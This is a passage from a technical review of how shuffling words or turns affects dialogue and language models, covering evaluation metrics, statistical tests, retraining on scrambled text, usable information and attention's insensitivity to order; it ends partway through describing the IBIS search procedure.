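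The score also measured changes of meaning poorly. For Niu and Bansal's recurrent model VHRED, histories with words replaced by their antonyms had a similarity of 0.98 to the originals, and histories with added negations had 0.96. Deleting common function words, which mostly preserves the meaning, lowered the similarity to 0.61. *Evaluating Coherence in Dialogue Systems using Entailment* (2019) criticises scores of this type for treating each word as independent of the others in its sentence.

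That paper instead proposes using an entailment classifier, a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Position Matters!* (Su, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), for example, used one to score how far a reply followed from each of several background facts. To compare replies from before and after a change, one could count them as equivalent if each follows from the other. This should catch an added "not", but it is less suited to questions and greetings, which make up much of ordinary conversation. The classifier may itself be insensitive to word order, as *UnNatural Language Inference* found for several such models.

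### Changes that happen without any perturbation

Chat models usually sample their replies at random from the predicted probabilities, so the same history can produce different replies. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) measured the effect of this randomness when a model repeatedly receives its own output as input. Inserting text into the loop changed the final state in up to 67% of runs, but two runs with no insertion ended in different states about 35% of the time, so roughly half of the apparent effect was noise.

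A sound comparison therefore needs several replies to each version of the history. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose the following test:

1. Generate $k$ replies to the original input and $k$ to the altered one.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair of replies to the original input, which shows how much they vary anyway, and of every pair with one reply from each group.
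3. Measure how far apart these two sets of similarities are.
4. Pool the $2k$ replies, divide them at random into two groups many times over, and count how often a random division gives a difference at least as large as the real one.

If random divisions rarely produce a difference as large as the observed one, the alteration probably had an effect. Rauba and colleagues tried this by telling GPT-4 to answer a healthcare question in various roles. The difference was 0.25 for "medical practitioner" and 0.28 for "NeurIPS reviewer" (NeurIPS is an AI conference). Comparison with the random divisions showed that only the second was statistically significant, while the first was within the range of chance.

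The result also depends on the similarity measure. With one embedding model, none of four medical roles had a significant effect, but with three others, all four had small but significant effects. BLEU detected an effect from the role of nurse, which should not have mattered, and was much more sensitive than the embeddings to the roles of comedian and child. A non-significant result is not evidence that a model is insensitive, because a test with few replies can miss a real effect. Rauba and colleagues detected no effect from any of the eight roles in prompts of 800 tokens or more.

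With enough replies, almost any edit produces a statistically significant change. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) reports that conventional tests often find a change even when the edit is irrelevant to the meaning. It proposes testing whether an edit changes the replies more than a set of harmless rewordings does. For word order, this would mean comparing the effect of a shuffle with that of a paraphrase.

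### Task scores

When a conversation has a purpose, one can measure whether the model still achieves it. Niu and Bansal used F1, which combines precision and recall, to check whether a reply mentioned the same technical actions and objects as the human reply. This score is designed to ignore wording. When they swapped neighbouring words, VHRED's F1 barely changed, even though its replies were noticeably different. The F1 also had little room to fall, because it was only about 6 out of 100 for actions and below 4 for objects before the swaps.

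An average can also stay flat while individual answers change. *perturber* (2026) made small edits to 1,172 multiple-choice science questions. Extra spaces lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points, or four questions, and typing errors lowered it by 2.30 points. A net loss of four correct answers could come from four changed answers or from a hundred that mostly cancelled out, so it is better to report the number of changed answers as well. *Brittlebench* (2026) separates the variation in scores due to a model's brittleness from the variation due to task difficulty.

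For the MutualFriends task, Niu and Bansal measured the completion rate, the percentage of conversations in which two bots found their common friend. It was 94% with normal messages and still 82% when they replaced every word with a random one, because the bots could also guess by selecting friends from their lists. Damage to the language can therefore lower this score by only 12 points. The number of turns was more revealing, rising from 16 to 23.

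### Human and model judges

People can judge whether a reply still makes sense, which none of the automatic scores establishes, but their verdict depends on what they are asked. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022) compared several ways of rating chatbots and found that some detected far more significant differences between bots than others. Labelling specific behaviours was in some cases more sensitive than rating on a scale, though for relevance the scale did as well or slightly better. If judges see no difference between replies to intact and shuffled histories, the rating method may be too coarse. The judges' expertise also matters. Niu and Bansal considered their crowdworkers good at judging whether a reply was natural and coherent, but not whether its technical advice was right.

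Trained models can replace human judges at lower cost. The scores from an early one, in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017), had a correlation of 0.954 with people's average ratings of whole systems, far higher than BLEU's, but the comparison covered only four systems. *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* (2022) found that several trained judges gave high scores to a single fixed reply, such as a friendly question about hobbies, and one gave high scores to a string of punctuation and swear words. If a judge rewards a stock reply whatever came before it, its scores will also show no effect from shuffling.

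Evaluators must also decide which history to show the judge. A judge who sees the intact history can tell whether the reply fits what the speakers meant. But the best reply to a shuffled line such as "clothing want coat silk me Could to" may be to ask what the customer means, and a judge who sees only the intact history would mark that reply down.

### Controls

What a score means depends on what it is compared with. Replacing the history with random words gives a baseline for how badly a model does without useful context. *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems* applies this idea to translation, and counts a model as using the context only if it does better with the correct context than with a random one. In dialogue, shuffling has removed all of the history's value if the model does as badly as with random words, and none if it does as well as with the intact history.

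Random edits can also help test explanations for a change in behaviour. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) tested whether toxic language in a prompt makes models less accurate. Random edits lowered the accuracy of all seven models by between 7% and 36%, though the drop was not significant for one model. In six of the models, random edits lowered accuracy more than mildly toxic edits did. Disruption alone could therefore account for much of the effect of mild toxicity.

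Perturbations that are being compared should change equal amounts of text. Feng and colleagues compared removing the turns that had prompted the reply with removing the other turns. There were more of the other turns, so they also ran a version that removed the same number of each. Sankar and colleagues did not match the number of words deleted in this way. Deleting all nouns harmed the DailyDialog transformer more than deleting a random 30% of the words, but we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the number deleted.

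Shuffling also tends to change short turns less than long ones. A random shuffle leaves one word in its original place on average, however long the turn is. This hardly matters in a turn of twenty words, but a turn of two different words has a 50% chance of staying the same. Conversations contain many short turns, so it would help to report how many words moved.

Some shuffles do more damage than others, so each conversation also needs to be shuffled several times. Su and colleagues used 50 random orders of their background facts and reported the standard deviation. *Reducing Sensitivity on Speaker Names for Text Generation from Dialogues* (2023) randomly replaced the speakers' names five times, changed them back in the output, and measured how much the outputs differed and the range of their quality scores.

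The hardest thing to control is whether the edit should have made a difference. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical recommendations, clinicians identified the cases in which rewording had changed the right answer, which made up as many as 26.5% of cases when the tone was changed. Most of the models' loss of accuracy remained after these cases were excluded. GPT-4o's accuracy, for instance, still fell from 96.0% to 86.6% when the patient sounded uncertain. A word-shuffle test would need the opposite filter, keeping only the shuffled conversations for which human readers could no longer work out a suitable reply. If a model's reply stayed the same in those conversations, that would be much stronger evidence that it had ignored something it needed.

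### Which score answers which question

Sankar and colleagues' figures answer the first question in the table below, and the second one roughly. The remaining questions need generated replies.

| Question | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| How much less probable did the true reply become? | Perplexity increase in nats per token, ideally also token by token |
| How much of the history's value depended on word order? | Share of the benefit lost, with an empty history that the model has met in training |
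| Would the user see different words? | Identical-reply rate or BLEU between replies, compared with repeated generation |
| Would the reply mean something different? | Sentence embeddings or an entailment classifier, with several replies per history |
| Would the conversation still achieve its purpose? | F1, accuracy or completion rate, compared with random words |
| Would the reply still be appropriate? | Human judges, or a model judge that stock replies do not fool |

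## Scrambling at test time and training on scrambled text

Sankar and colleagues trained their models on ordered text and shuffled the words only at test time, so part of any increase in perplexity may come from unfamiliar text rather than from lost information. Telling these apart also requires training a new model on only scrambled text and measuring how much worse it predicts than a model trained on ordered text.

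### How far back word order matters to an LSTM

The test-time method goes back to Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*. They trained LSTM language models on 0.9 million words of Wall Street Journal articles and 2.1 million words of Wikipedia. To find out how much context the models used, they supplied only the most recent tokens and varied the number. Perplexity came within 1% of its best value at about 150 tokens for the news articles and 250 for Wikipedia. The last 10 tokens were enough to predict determiners such as "the", while rare words needed more than 200.

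They then tested word order within the last 300 tokens. To test local order, they shuffled the words within a 20-token window, about the length of a sentence, and moved the window progressively further back. Shuffling the most recent 20 tokens did a lot of damage, but shuffling an earlier window did very little. To test global order, they shuffled everything before a certain point, which had no effect as long as the latest 50 tokens stayed intact. So between 20 and 50 tokens back, a word's approximate position mattered, but its exact place in the sentence hardly did.

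A model that ignored everything beyond 50 tokens would give the same result, so Khandelwal and colleagues also replaced the distant words with a random passage of the same length from the training data. The replacement raised the loss more than shuffling did, so the LSTM was using the distant words but not their order. They concluded that it kept the distant past only as "a rough semantic field or topic".

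*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) applies the same control to large reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The experiment scrambled this reasoning for problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. With the words shuffled, the models still reached an accuracy of 62% to 90%. With random words in their place, drawn with the same frequencies, accuracy was between 0% and 2.67%. (The task may be an easy one for scrambled text, since the answer to an AIME problem is a single number, and a shuffle leaves that number intact.)

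Shuffling tokens instead of words lowered accuracy almost as much as random replacement did, to 1.33% for OLMo-3.1-32B and 3.33% for GPT-OSS-120B. Many words consist of several tokens, so a token shuffle breaks up words as well as reordering them. This complicates comparisons between studies, because some shuffle words and others shuffle tokens.

### Why test-time losses are upper bounds

Khandelwal and colleagues describe all their measured losses as upper bounds, because the losses would probably be smaller if the model had also trained on the altered text. In their example, cutting the context to 13 tokens at test time raised perplexity by 25%. An LSTM that other researchers had trained with only 13 tokens of context had a perplexity just 8% higher than with unlimited context. The training methods differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that about two thirds of the 25% increase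 came from the mismatch between training and test.

The reasoning behind the upper bound is short. Let $L(\theta, x)$ be the average loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on intact text, $L(\theta, x')$ its loss on shuffled text, and $\theta^*$ the best parameters for intact text. Then

$$L(\theta^*, x') - L(\theta^*, x) \;\ge\; \min_\theta L(\theta, x') - L(\theta^*, x)$$

The left side is the test-time increase, and the right side is the increase that remains after retraining on shuffled text. The right side cannot be larger, because $\theta^*$ is one of the candidates for the minimum.

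A large test-time increase is therefore ambiguous, but a small one limits how much retraining on shuffled words could raise the loss. Shuffling at test time raised the loss of Sankar and colleagues' DailyDialog transformer by 0.005 nats per token, so by this inequality retraining could not have raised it by more than that. The inequality assumes, however, that training found the best parameters for intact text. Training on 13,000 dialogues may well not have found them, in which case the 0.005 describes this particular trained model and is little evidence of how much word order helps prediction.

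The results of He, Liu and Cho point that way, since pretraining on news made their network much more sensitive to shuffling. But their figures are upper bounds too. Perplexity on DailyDialog rose by 41%, perhaps partly because a shuffled history looks so different from the 100 million well-formed sentences used in pretraining. Without retraining the network on shuffled text, we can't tell how much of the increase comes from lost information.

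### Longer distances and larger models

Transformers can draw on much more text than the LSTMs of 2018, but early tests found a similar pattern. *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* also found the 50-token limit. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested a transformer with 490 million parameters that could read 8,192 tokens of a book. Shuffling up to 6,000 of the earliest tokens, or replacing them with tokens from another book, barely changed overall perplexity as long as the latest 2,000 tokens stayed intact. Shuffling lowered it slightly.

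A few tokens did depend on distant details. In one novel, the model had to predict the title "Chapter V" 2,300 tokens after the title "Chapter IV". When Sun and colleagues changed the earlier title to "Chapter V", the loss on the "V" in the later title rose by more than 10, enough to make a near-certain token very unlikely.

Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, measured the value of order at different distances with two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The main results come from Llama, on ten collections of writing and speech in seven languages. For each document, Barenholtz took 30 tokens from the middle and computed their perplexity with 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 tokens of preceding context, once in the original order and once shuffled. If $a$ and $b$ are two successive context lengths, the value of order at distance $d = \sqrt{ab}$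 is

$$P(d) = \frac{\text{PPL}_a - \text{PPL}_b}{b-a} - \frac{\text{PPL}'_a - \text{PPL}'_b}{b-a}$$

where PPL is the perplexity with ordered context and PPL′ the perplexity with shuffled context. The first fraction is the benefit of each additional token when the context is in order, and the second is the same benefit when it is shuffled.

$P(d)$ fell roughly in proportion to $1/d$. The average exponent was 1.04, so order was worth about 9% as much per token at a distance of 100 tokens as at 10, and about 0.8% as much at 1,000. It stayed positive over the whole range. Because there are ten times as many tokens between 100 and 1,000 as between 10 and 100, the two bands contributed almost equally in total. (With log-probabilities in place of perplexities the exponent was 1.18, and each band contributed about a third less than the one before.)

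This need not contradict the 50-token limit, because the two experiments measure different things. Khandelwal and colleagues left the nearest words intact when they shuffled the distant ones, while Barenholtz's shuffled condition scrambles everything, including the words just before the target. A positive value at 500 tokens therefore means that a longer ordered context helps more than a longer scrambled one, which could be true even if the order of words 500 tokens back made no difference by itself.

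Barenholtz also ran a closer equivalent of the 2018 test, shuffling only one distant band and leaving all nearer text intact. The effect was again positive at every distance, but it fell faster with distance, with an exponent of about 1.3. The order of whole sentences mattered mainly within the last 100 tokens. Llama therefore appears to make slight use of word order at distances where the LSTM made no detectable use of it.

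It is hard to say how slight, because Llama had not been trained on shuffled text and the upper-bound problem applies here too. At long range, additional shuffled context brought almost no benefit. Yet the LSTM did benefit from distant shuffled words when the nearest 50 tokens were intact. Perhaps Llama could have used the shuffled words too, if the scrambled text right before the target had not disrupted its predictions. As a control, Barenholtz tested sequences of random tokens and found a $P(d)$ near zero. But random tokens are just as disordered before shuffling as after it, so this control cannot measure how much unfamiliar order harms prediction.

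The shuffle also moved individual tokens, so it broke up words made of several tokens. Some of what $P(d)$ measures as an effect of word order may come from the order of pieces within words, particularly in languages with long words, such as Finnish and Turkish.

None of the ten collections consisted of dialogue. The nearest was a set of interviews in spontaneous English, from which Barenholtz kept only the interviewees' speech. It was also the only collection where the value of order showed signs of a cutoff within the measured range, at around 276 tokens.

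### Usable information

Retraining needs a measure that takes the model's abilities into account. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) explains why with the example of encrypting a sentence whose sentiment a model has to predict. The encrypted sentence contains as much Shannon information about the sentiment as the original, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But the model can no longer use that information, so its predictions get worse.

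Usable information, a measure introduced by Xu and colleagues, counts only what a given class of models can learn to extract. O'Connor and Andreas define the usable information that an input $X$ contains about a target $Y$, for a class of models $\mathcal{V}$, as

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = \inf_{p_1 \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}[-\log p_1(Y)] - \inf_{p_2 \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}[-\log p_2(Y \mid X)]$$

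The first term is the lowest loss that any model in the class can achieve without the input, and the second is the lowest loss with it. In practice, one trains a model without $X$ and another with $X$, then subtracts the second model's loss on new text from the first's.

To find the effect of a shuffle, O'Connor and Andreas trained a third model on the shuffled input and calculated what they call the ablated information:

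$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

This measure has the same form as the share of the dialogue history's benefit that shuffling destroys, except that each loss comes from a separate model, tested under the condition it was trained in.

The models used the GPT-2 architecture and were trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia. Each predicted 512-token stretches of text in normal order. The full-information model also received the preceding 512 tokens, the no-information model did not, and the third kind received them in altered form. O'Connor and Andreas scored the first 256 predicted tokens (the mid-range condition) separately from the last 256 (the long-range condition), where at least 256 intact tokens separated the altered text from the word to be predicted.

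Extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by roughly 4%. Suppose it fell from 25 to 24. The losses are the logarithms of these values, 3.219 and 3.178 nats, so the additional text reduced the loss by 0.041 nats per token. Now suppose that a model trained with the additional text shuffled reaches a perplexity of 24.84, or 3.212 nats. Its loss is 0.034 nats above the full-information model's, so shuffling removes about 84% of the gain. This is the share that O'Connor and Andreas found for shuffling all the words in the long-range condition. In this example, it amounts to a rise in perplexity of only 3.5%.

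The table lists the share of usable information that each change removed.

| Change to the earlier 512 tokens | Mid-range | Long-range |
|---|---|---|
| All words shuffled | 41% | 84% |
| Groups of three words shuffled, order within each group kept | 31% | 50% |
| Groups of three words shuffled within each sentence | 16% | 35% |
| Words shuffled within each group of three | 14% | 41% |
| Sentences shuffled, order within each sentence kept | 17% | 14% |
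| Text replaced by the 512 tokens that preceded it | 55% | 69% |

Shuffling words within groups of three can turn "man bites dog" into "dog bites man", but in the mid-range condition it removed only 14% of the benefit the model got from the earlier text. Most of that benefit therefore did not depend on who did what to whom.

The detailed results are less extreme than the abstract's claim that shuffling the words within sentences, or deleting everything except the nouns, removes less than 15% in both conditions. Keeping only the nouns removed 20% in the mid-range condition. Shuffling all the words within each sentence, which is the closest counterpart to a word shuffle within turns, removed 55% in the long-range condition. At that distance, a passage with all its words shuffled was less useful than an older passage in normal order (84% against 69%). These models therefore got much of the benefit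 of distant text from its order, although the benefit was small to begin with. This effect would have been hard to detect in the 2018 LSTM, which gained almost nothing from text more than about 200 tokens away.

The percentages are only approximate. In the long-range condition, models that received only the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs predicted better than the full-information model. Deleting words cannot add information, so O'Connor and Andreas suspect that the deletions reduced overfitting. Their model's perplexity differed by about 11% between training text and new text, much more than the 4% benefit they were trying to break down. Each figure is also an average of only two training runs.

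### Why deleting words hurts at test time but not after retraining

O'Connor and Andreas repeated several of these experiments at test time, using the model they had trained with padding in part of its context. In the mid-range condition, small shuffles within sentences again did the least damage. But deletions that had removed little or no usable information in the earlier experiments now made the predictions considerably worse.

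The likely explanation is that deletion keeps the useful words but leaves them in a kind of text that the model has never processed. In one example sentence, "will join the board as a nonexecutive director" shrinks to "board director" when only the nouns remain. A model trained on ordinary English has learned to interpret "director" from the words around it and to continue a text in the style it began in. After a page of bare nouns, it may give too little probability to words like "the". A model trained on noun lists followed by normal prose can learn that the list indicates the subject and that ordinary grammar resumes after it.

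Khandelwal and colleagues' results are ambiguous in the same way. Deleting all content words more than five tokens before the target raised the LSTM's perplexity by about 65%. Deleting the same number of random words raised it by only 17%, so the amount of deleted text does not explain the difference. But perplexity might have risen by much less than 65% if the model had been retrained on text with those content words deleted.

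In the 2019 result, deleting the nouns harmed the DailyDialog transformer about 17 times as much as shuffling the words. Some of the harm from deletion may have come from the unfamiliar input rather than the lost information, so the factor of 17 is probably not a good estimate of how much nouns matter relative to word order. Nouns surely carried some information, since O'Connor and Andreas found that keeping only function words, such as articles and prepositions, removed considerably more information than keeping only nouns. The small effect of shuffling is less open to doubt, because unfamiliar input could only have exaggerated it.

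### Dialogue models trained on shuffled turns

Saleh and colleagues shuffled the turns, rather than the words, of every training conversation in DailyDialog, trained new dialogue models on them, and tested the models on conversations in the normal order. Because the replies were shuffled together with the histories, the models mostly learned in training to predict turns that did not answer the turn before.

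The small models in the table had about 14 million parameters and learned only from DailyDialog. The large ones had about 70 million and were first pretrained on Wikipedia. Probing accuracy is the average over the eight classification tasks that use the encoder's output. (The table recalculates these averages from the individual tasks, because three of the printed averages do not match them.)

| Model | Perplexity, ordered training | Perplexity, shuffled training | Probing accuracy, ordered | Probing accuracy, shuffled |
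|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small recurrent | 27.2 | 29.0 | 64.4% | 63.6% |
| Small recurrent with attention | 26.0 | 28.8 | 67.8% | 67.9% |
| Small transformer | 29.3 | 30.8 | 60.7% | 58.9% |
| Large recurrent | 17.0 | 19.1 | 73.6% | 73.4% |
| Large recurrent with attention | 16.5 | 19.6 | 74.0% | 73.4% |
| Large transformer | 19.8 | 21.4 | 65.0% | 63.8% |

Saleh and colleagues put the average gap in perplexity at less than 2 points and call it minor. The six gaps average 2.15 points, however, and some of them seem too large to call minor. For the large recurrent model with attention, shuffled training raised perplexity by 19%, which makes a ten-token reply less than a fifth as probable. Shuffled training also raised perplexity by a larger percentage in each large model than in the small model of the same design.

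Models trained on shuffled conversations still came remarkably close to those trained on ordered ones. A shuffled conversation keeps its topic, its vocabulary and the grammar within each turn, and these seem to account for most of the reduction in perplexity on DailyDialog.

The probing averages differ even less, by 1.8 points at most, but the effect varies by task. Shuffled training lowered accuracy at recognising a speaker's sentiment for all six models, by between 2.5 and 6.8 points. It never lowered accuracy at identifying a conversation's topic, and it raised the small transformer's by 8.4 points. This makes sense, because a speaker's mood often depends on what somebody has just said, while the topic stays the same in any order. Other tasks, such as classifying a single question, do not involve turn order, so they pull the average difference towards zero.

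### Shuffling in training, at test time, or both

Training on shuffled turns and testing on ordered ones also creates a mismatch. In *Utterance-level Dialogue Understanding*, Ghosal, Majumder and colleagues (2020) tested all four combinations of ordered and shuffled turns in training and testing. Their models labelled every turn of a conversation with, for example, the speaker's intent or emotion, rather than producing replies. One network converted each turn into a vector, and a recurrent network then combined the vectors of the whole conversation, including later turns.

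The table gives F1 scores (higher is better) for three of the tasks: identifying the user's intent in MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about restaurants, trains and hotels; the type of each turn, such as question or request, in DailyDialog; and the speaker's emotion in IEMOCAP, a set of recorded conversations between two people. The last row is for a classifier that received only the turn to be labelled.

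| Training | Test | Intent | Type of turn | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | Ordered | 96.14 | 84.62 | 61.74 |
| Ordered | Shuffled | 67.91 | 76.65 | 57.63 |
| Shuffled | Ordered | 91.34 | 81.82 | 59.74 |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | 90.78 | 81.84 | 59.82 |
| Single turn | Single turn | 84.30 | 80.71 | 52.04 |

On the intent task, shuffling only at test time lowered the model's score by 28 points, to 16 points below the classifier with no context. A model trained and tested on shuffled conversations scored 90.78, more than 6 points above that classifier, so the other turns are still useful out of order. Retraining recovered about four fifths of the test-time loss.

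This is probably because a user looking for a train tends to talk about trains for several turns in a row, so the neighbouring turns indicate the intent. A model trained on ordered conversations learns to rely on those turns, but after a shuffle they may be about a hotel. Training on shuffled conversations teaches the model not to rely on them and to use the rest of the conversation in some other way. The very large increases in perplexity that Sankar and colleagues got from shuffling turns in bAbI may have a similar cause, and retraining on shuffled conversations might remove most of them.

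With the single-turn classifier as a baseline, we can estimate how much of the context's benefit depended on order, by analogy with ablated information. For intent, context added 11.84 points, and shuffling in both training and test removed 5.36 of them, or 45%. The share was 71% for the type of turn and 20% for emotion. The losses from shuffling only at test time would give shares of 238%, 204% and 42%, respectively.

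The models trained on shuffled conversations also scored almost the same on ordered and shuffled test conversations, gaining at most half a point from the correct order. They had learned to do without turn order. A model can therefore be insensitive to order at test time because order didn't help during training, even if it would be useful in the test.

Neither of these studies shuffled the words inside turns. To find out how much usable information word order holds in dialogue, one would have to train the same model three times, with intact histories, with shuffled histories and with none. Ethayarajh and colleagues also offer a version of the measure for single examples, which could locate the conversations where order matters:

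$$\text{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 g'(y \mid x) - \log_2 g(y)$$

Here $g'$ is a model trained with the input and $g$ a model trained without it. If the true reply has a probability of 1/8 given the history and 1/64 without it, the history provides 3 bits of information about the reply. If a model trained on shuffled histories gives the same reply a probability of 1/16, the shuffled history provides 2 bits, and word order accounts for the remaining bit. Ethayarajh and colleagues made such comparisons on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a model must judge whether one sentence follows from the other. They found that word order had a limited impact on the difficulty of the task, even though reordering a sentence can change what follows from it.

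## Ignoring word order and restoring it

If shuffling the words in the context leaves the true reply as probable as before, two opposite explanations are possible. The model may ignore word order and predict the reply from the words alone. Or it may reconstruct the original sentences from the shuffled words and predict the reply from those.

Let $x$ be the intact history, $x'$ the shuffled one and $b(x)$ the bag of words. The prediction of a model that ignores order is some function $g$ of the bag, which a shuffle does not change:

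$$P(y \mid x') = g(y, b(x')) = g(y, b(x)) = P(y \mid x)$$

A model that restores order applies some procedure $r$ that recovers the original text:

$$P(y \mid x') = P(y \mid r(x')) = P(y \mid x)$$

The perplexity increase is zero either way. But ignoring order takes no knowledge of grammar, while restoring it takes a good deal.

### Attention without position embeddings

A transformer that has no position embeddings ignores order automatically. Take one token of the history, with query $q$, and let the history's tokens have keys $k_1, \dots, k_n$ and values $v_1, \dots, v_n$. The attention output for that token is

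$$o = \frac{\sum_{j} e^{q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}}\, v_j}{\sum_{j} e^{q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}}}$$

Each key and value depends only on its own token's vector. A shuffle therefore changes only the order in which the network adds the terms. Suppose that in "man bites dog", the query of "bites" has a score of 2 with "man", 1 with "dog" and 0 with itself. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. Each word keeps the same weight in "dog bites man", so "man" still gets 67%.

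For the whole sequence, let $\Pi$ be the matrix that reorders the rows. Since $\Pi^T\Pi$ is the identity matrix,

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{\Pi Q K^T \Pi^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)\Pi V = \Pi\,\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The other operations in a layer process each token's vector separately. The second layer therefore receives the same vectors in a different order, and the same is true of every later layer in the encoder. The decoder takes a weighted sum of the final vectors, so its prediction is exactly the same for every ordering of the history.

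Such a model can still do more than count words. The vector for "bites" contains information from "man" and "dog", so it can represent that all three occur together. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues, 2022) compares such transformers to "heavily overparameterised bags-of-words".

An LSTM, by contrast, would have to learn to ignore order. Reading word $a$ and then word $b$ gives the state $f(b, f(a, h_0))$, and the reverse order gives $f(a, f(b, h_0))$, which is usually different.

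The permutation argument applies to encoders like the one in the 2019 transformer, but not to today's chat models, which are decoders and get some information about word order even without position embeddings.

### How the 2019 transformer encoded position

Sankar and colleagues do not describe their transformer's position embeddings, saying only that they used ParlAI's default settings. According to the documentation page ParlAI's *Transformer*, the framework's dialogue transformer calculates position embeddings from sine and cosine waves unless the user switches on learned ones. Another page, ParlAI's *Output Reranker*, lists learned embeddings as off by default, and the other defaults listed there match the 2019 model. Both pages describe a later version of the framework, though, so the original code may have differed.

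The results are better evidence that the model received some position information. Shuffling the turns raised its perplexity on all four datasets, whereas without any position information the perplexity would have stayed exactly the same. The model's design therefore allowed it to respond to word order, and the word shuffle had almost no effect because training did not make it do so.

If the position embeddings were sine and cosine waves, they may have contributed to the difference between shuffling words and shuffling turns. With 300-dimensional vectors, the embeddings of positions five places apart have a cosine similarity of about 0.74, and those 50 places apart about 0.51. A word shuffle usually moves a word only a few places, so it changes the encoder's input less than a turn shuffle does. But training can make a network amplify small differences, and nobody has reported how strongly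 this one responded to its position embeddings.

### What a word shuffle leaves in place

Ravishankar and colleagues investigated why position embeddings help a model that trains only on shuffled sentences, where they should be useless. They studied models that Sinha and colleagues had trained in 2021, all versions of RoBERTa, which learns by filling gaps in text. One version trained on ordinary text, another on text with the words of each sentence shuffled, and a third on ordinary text but without position embeddings. After fine-tuning on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the version trained on shuffled text scored an average of 3.3 points below the ordinary one, and the version without position embeddings scored 18.6 points below it.

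Ravishankar and colleagues gave the models intact sentences and trained a simple classifier to tell from two words' final vectors which word came first. The classifier was right about 81% of the time with the ordinary model, 65% to 72% with the model trained on shuffled text, and 50% to 53%, which is close to guessing, with the model without position embeddings. The permutation argument predicts the last result. The result for the model trained on shuffled text is harder to interpret, because that model received position embeddings along with the intact test sentences. The classifier may have detected these embeddings in the final vectors, which would not mean that the model used them to interpret the sentence.

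But the shuffled training text did contain some information about order, and Ravishankar and colleagues found three sources of it:

- **Parts of words.** Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words before splitting them into tokens, so the tokens of a long word stayed together and in order. A model could learn from them that neighbouring positions belong together.
- **Short sentences.** Some neighbouring words stay neighbours by chance. In a random shuffle of $n$ words, each original pair has a chance of $1/n$ of staying together in the right order, which is 5% in a sentence of 20 words but 33% in a sentence of three.
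- **Sentence length.** Some words are more common in short sentences, such as "thank" in "thank you", so a word is a clue to how far away the end of the sentence is.

One experiment tested the effect of sentence length by training small models on randomly drawn words. The position embeddings showed no pattern when short and long sequences had the same word frequencies, but a pattern appeared when the frequencies differed, even though the training data contained no real sentences.

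*Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models* (Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that parts of words matter. The researchers trained small models from scratch on reordered text from European Parliament speeches in ten languages. The models predicted text worse when the reordering broke up words than when it kept them whole, and the difference was largest in languages such as Finnish and Czech, whose words tend to have more tokens.

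The shuffled units in the silk-coat dialogue are whole words and punctuation marks, not parts of words. But conversations contain many short turns, so a small increase in perplexity may be partly due to words that stayed in order by chance.

*Local Structure Matters Most* (Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) measures how much of a text's structure different perturbations preserve. It measures local structure with an F-score for the pairs of neighbouring characters that survive, where 1 means all of them do. Global disorder is the average distance a character moves, as a fraction of the text's length. Shuffling the words of "The scholar is typesetting." into "scholar typesetting is The." gives a global disorder of 0.29 but preserves almost all local structure, at 0.92. Swapping neighbouring characters to get "heT cshlori sa typeesttnig." gives a global disorder of only 0.04 but reduces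 local structure to 0.32.

They applied about 50 such perturbations to GLUE and tested LSTMs, convolutional networks (which combine information from neighbouring tokens) and transformers, with and without pretraining. For every type of model, the GLUE score correlated strongly with local structure and only weakly with global disorder. Word shuffles count as mild perturbations by the measure of local structure because they leave nearly all the character pairs intact. The measure therefore hardly distinguishes a harmless shuffle from one that reverses the meaning. The result mostly concerns whether words stay recognisable, and does not establish that the order of whole words is unimportant.

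Ravishankar and colleagues' tests on harder tasks are more informative about the order of whole words. In one, the model must decide whom a pronoun refers to, as in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." Both names fit the topic equally well, so one needs to know who explained the theory to whom. On WinoGrande, a large set of such problems where guessing gives 50%, the ordinary model scored 62.9%, the one trained on shuffled words 55.7%, the one without position embeddings 52.7%, and one trained on sentences shuffled in groups of four words, with the order inside each group intact, 59.5%. On the reading test ReCoRD, the scores in the same order were 73.5, 61.1, 23.8 and 64.6. Fine-tuning on these tasks did not make up for what the models had missed in pretraining.

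Local word order also matters in human language processing. Ravishankar and colleagues cite a 2020 brain-imaging study by Mollica and colleagues, in which language areas responded to scrambled sentences much as they did to normal ones, as long as words that belong together stayed near each other. When scrambling moved those words far apart, the response fell to the level for lists of unconnected words.

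### Recovering a sentence from its words

If a bag of words usually has only one sensible order, then the order adds little information for a reader who knows the language well. Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021), in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, tested this idea with a search procedure called IBIS, short for inference by iterative shuffling. It looks for the order of a given set of words that a language model considers most probable:

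1. Start with a random order and calculate its probability with GPT-2, a language model from 2019.
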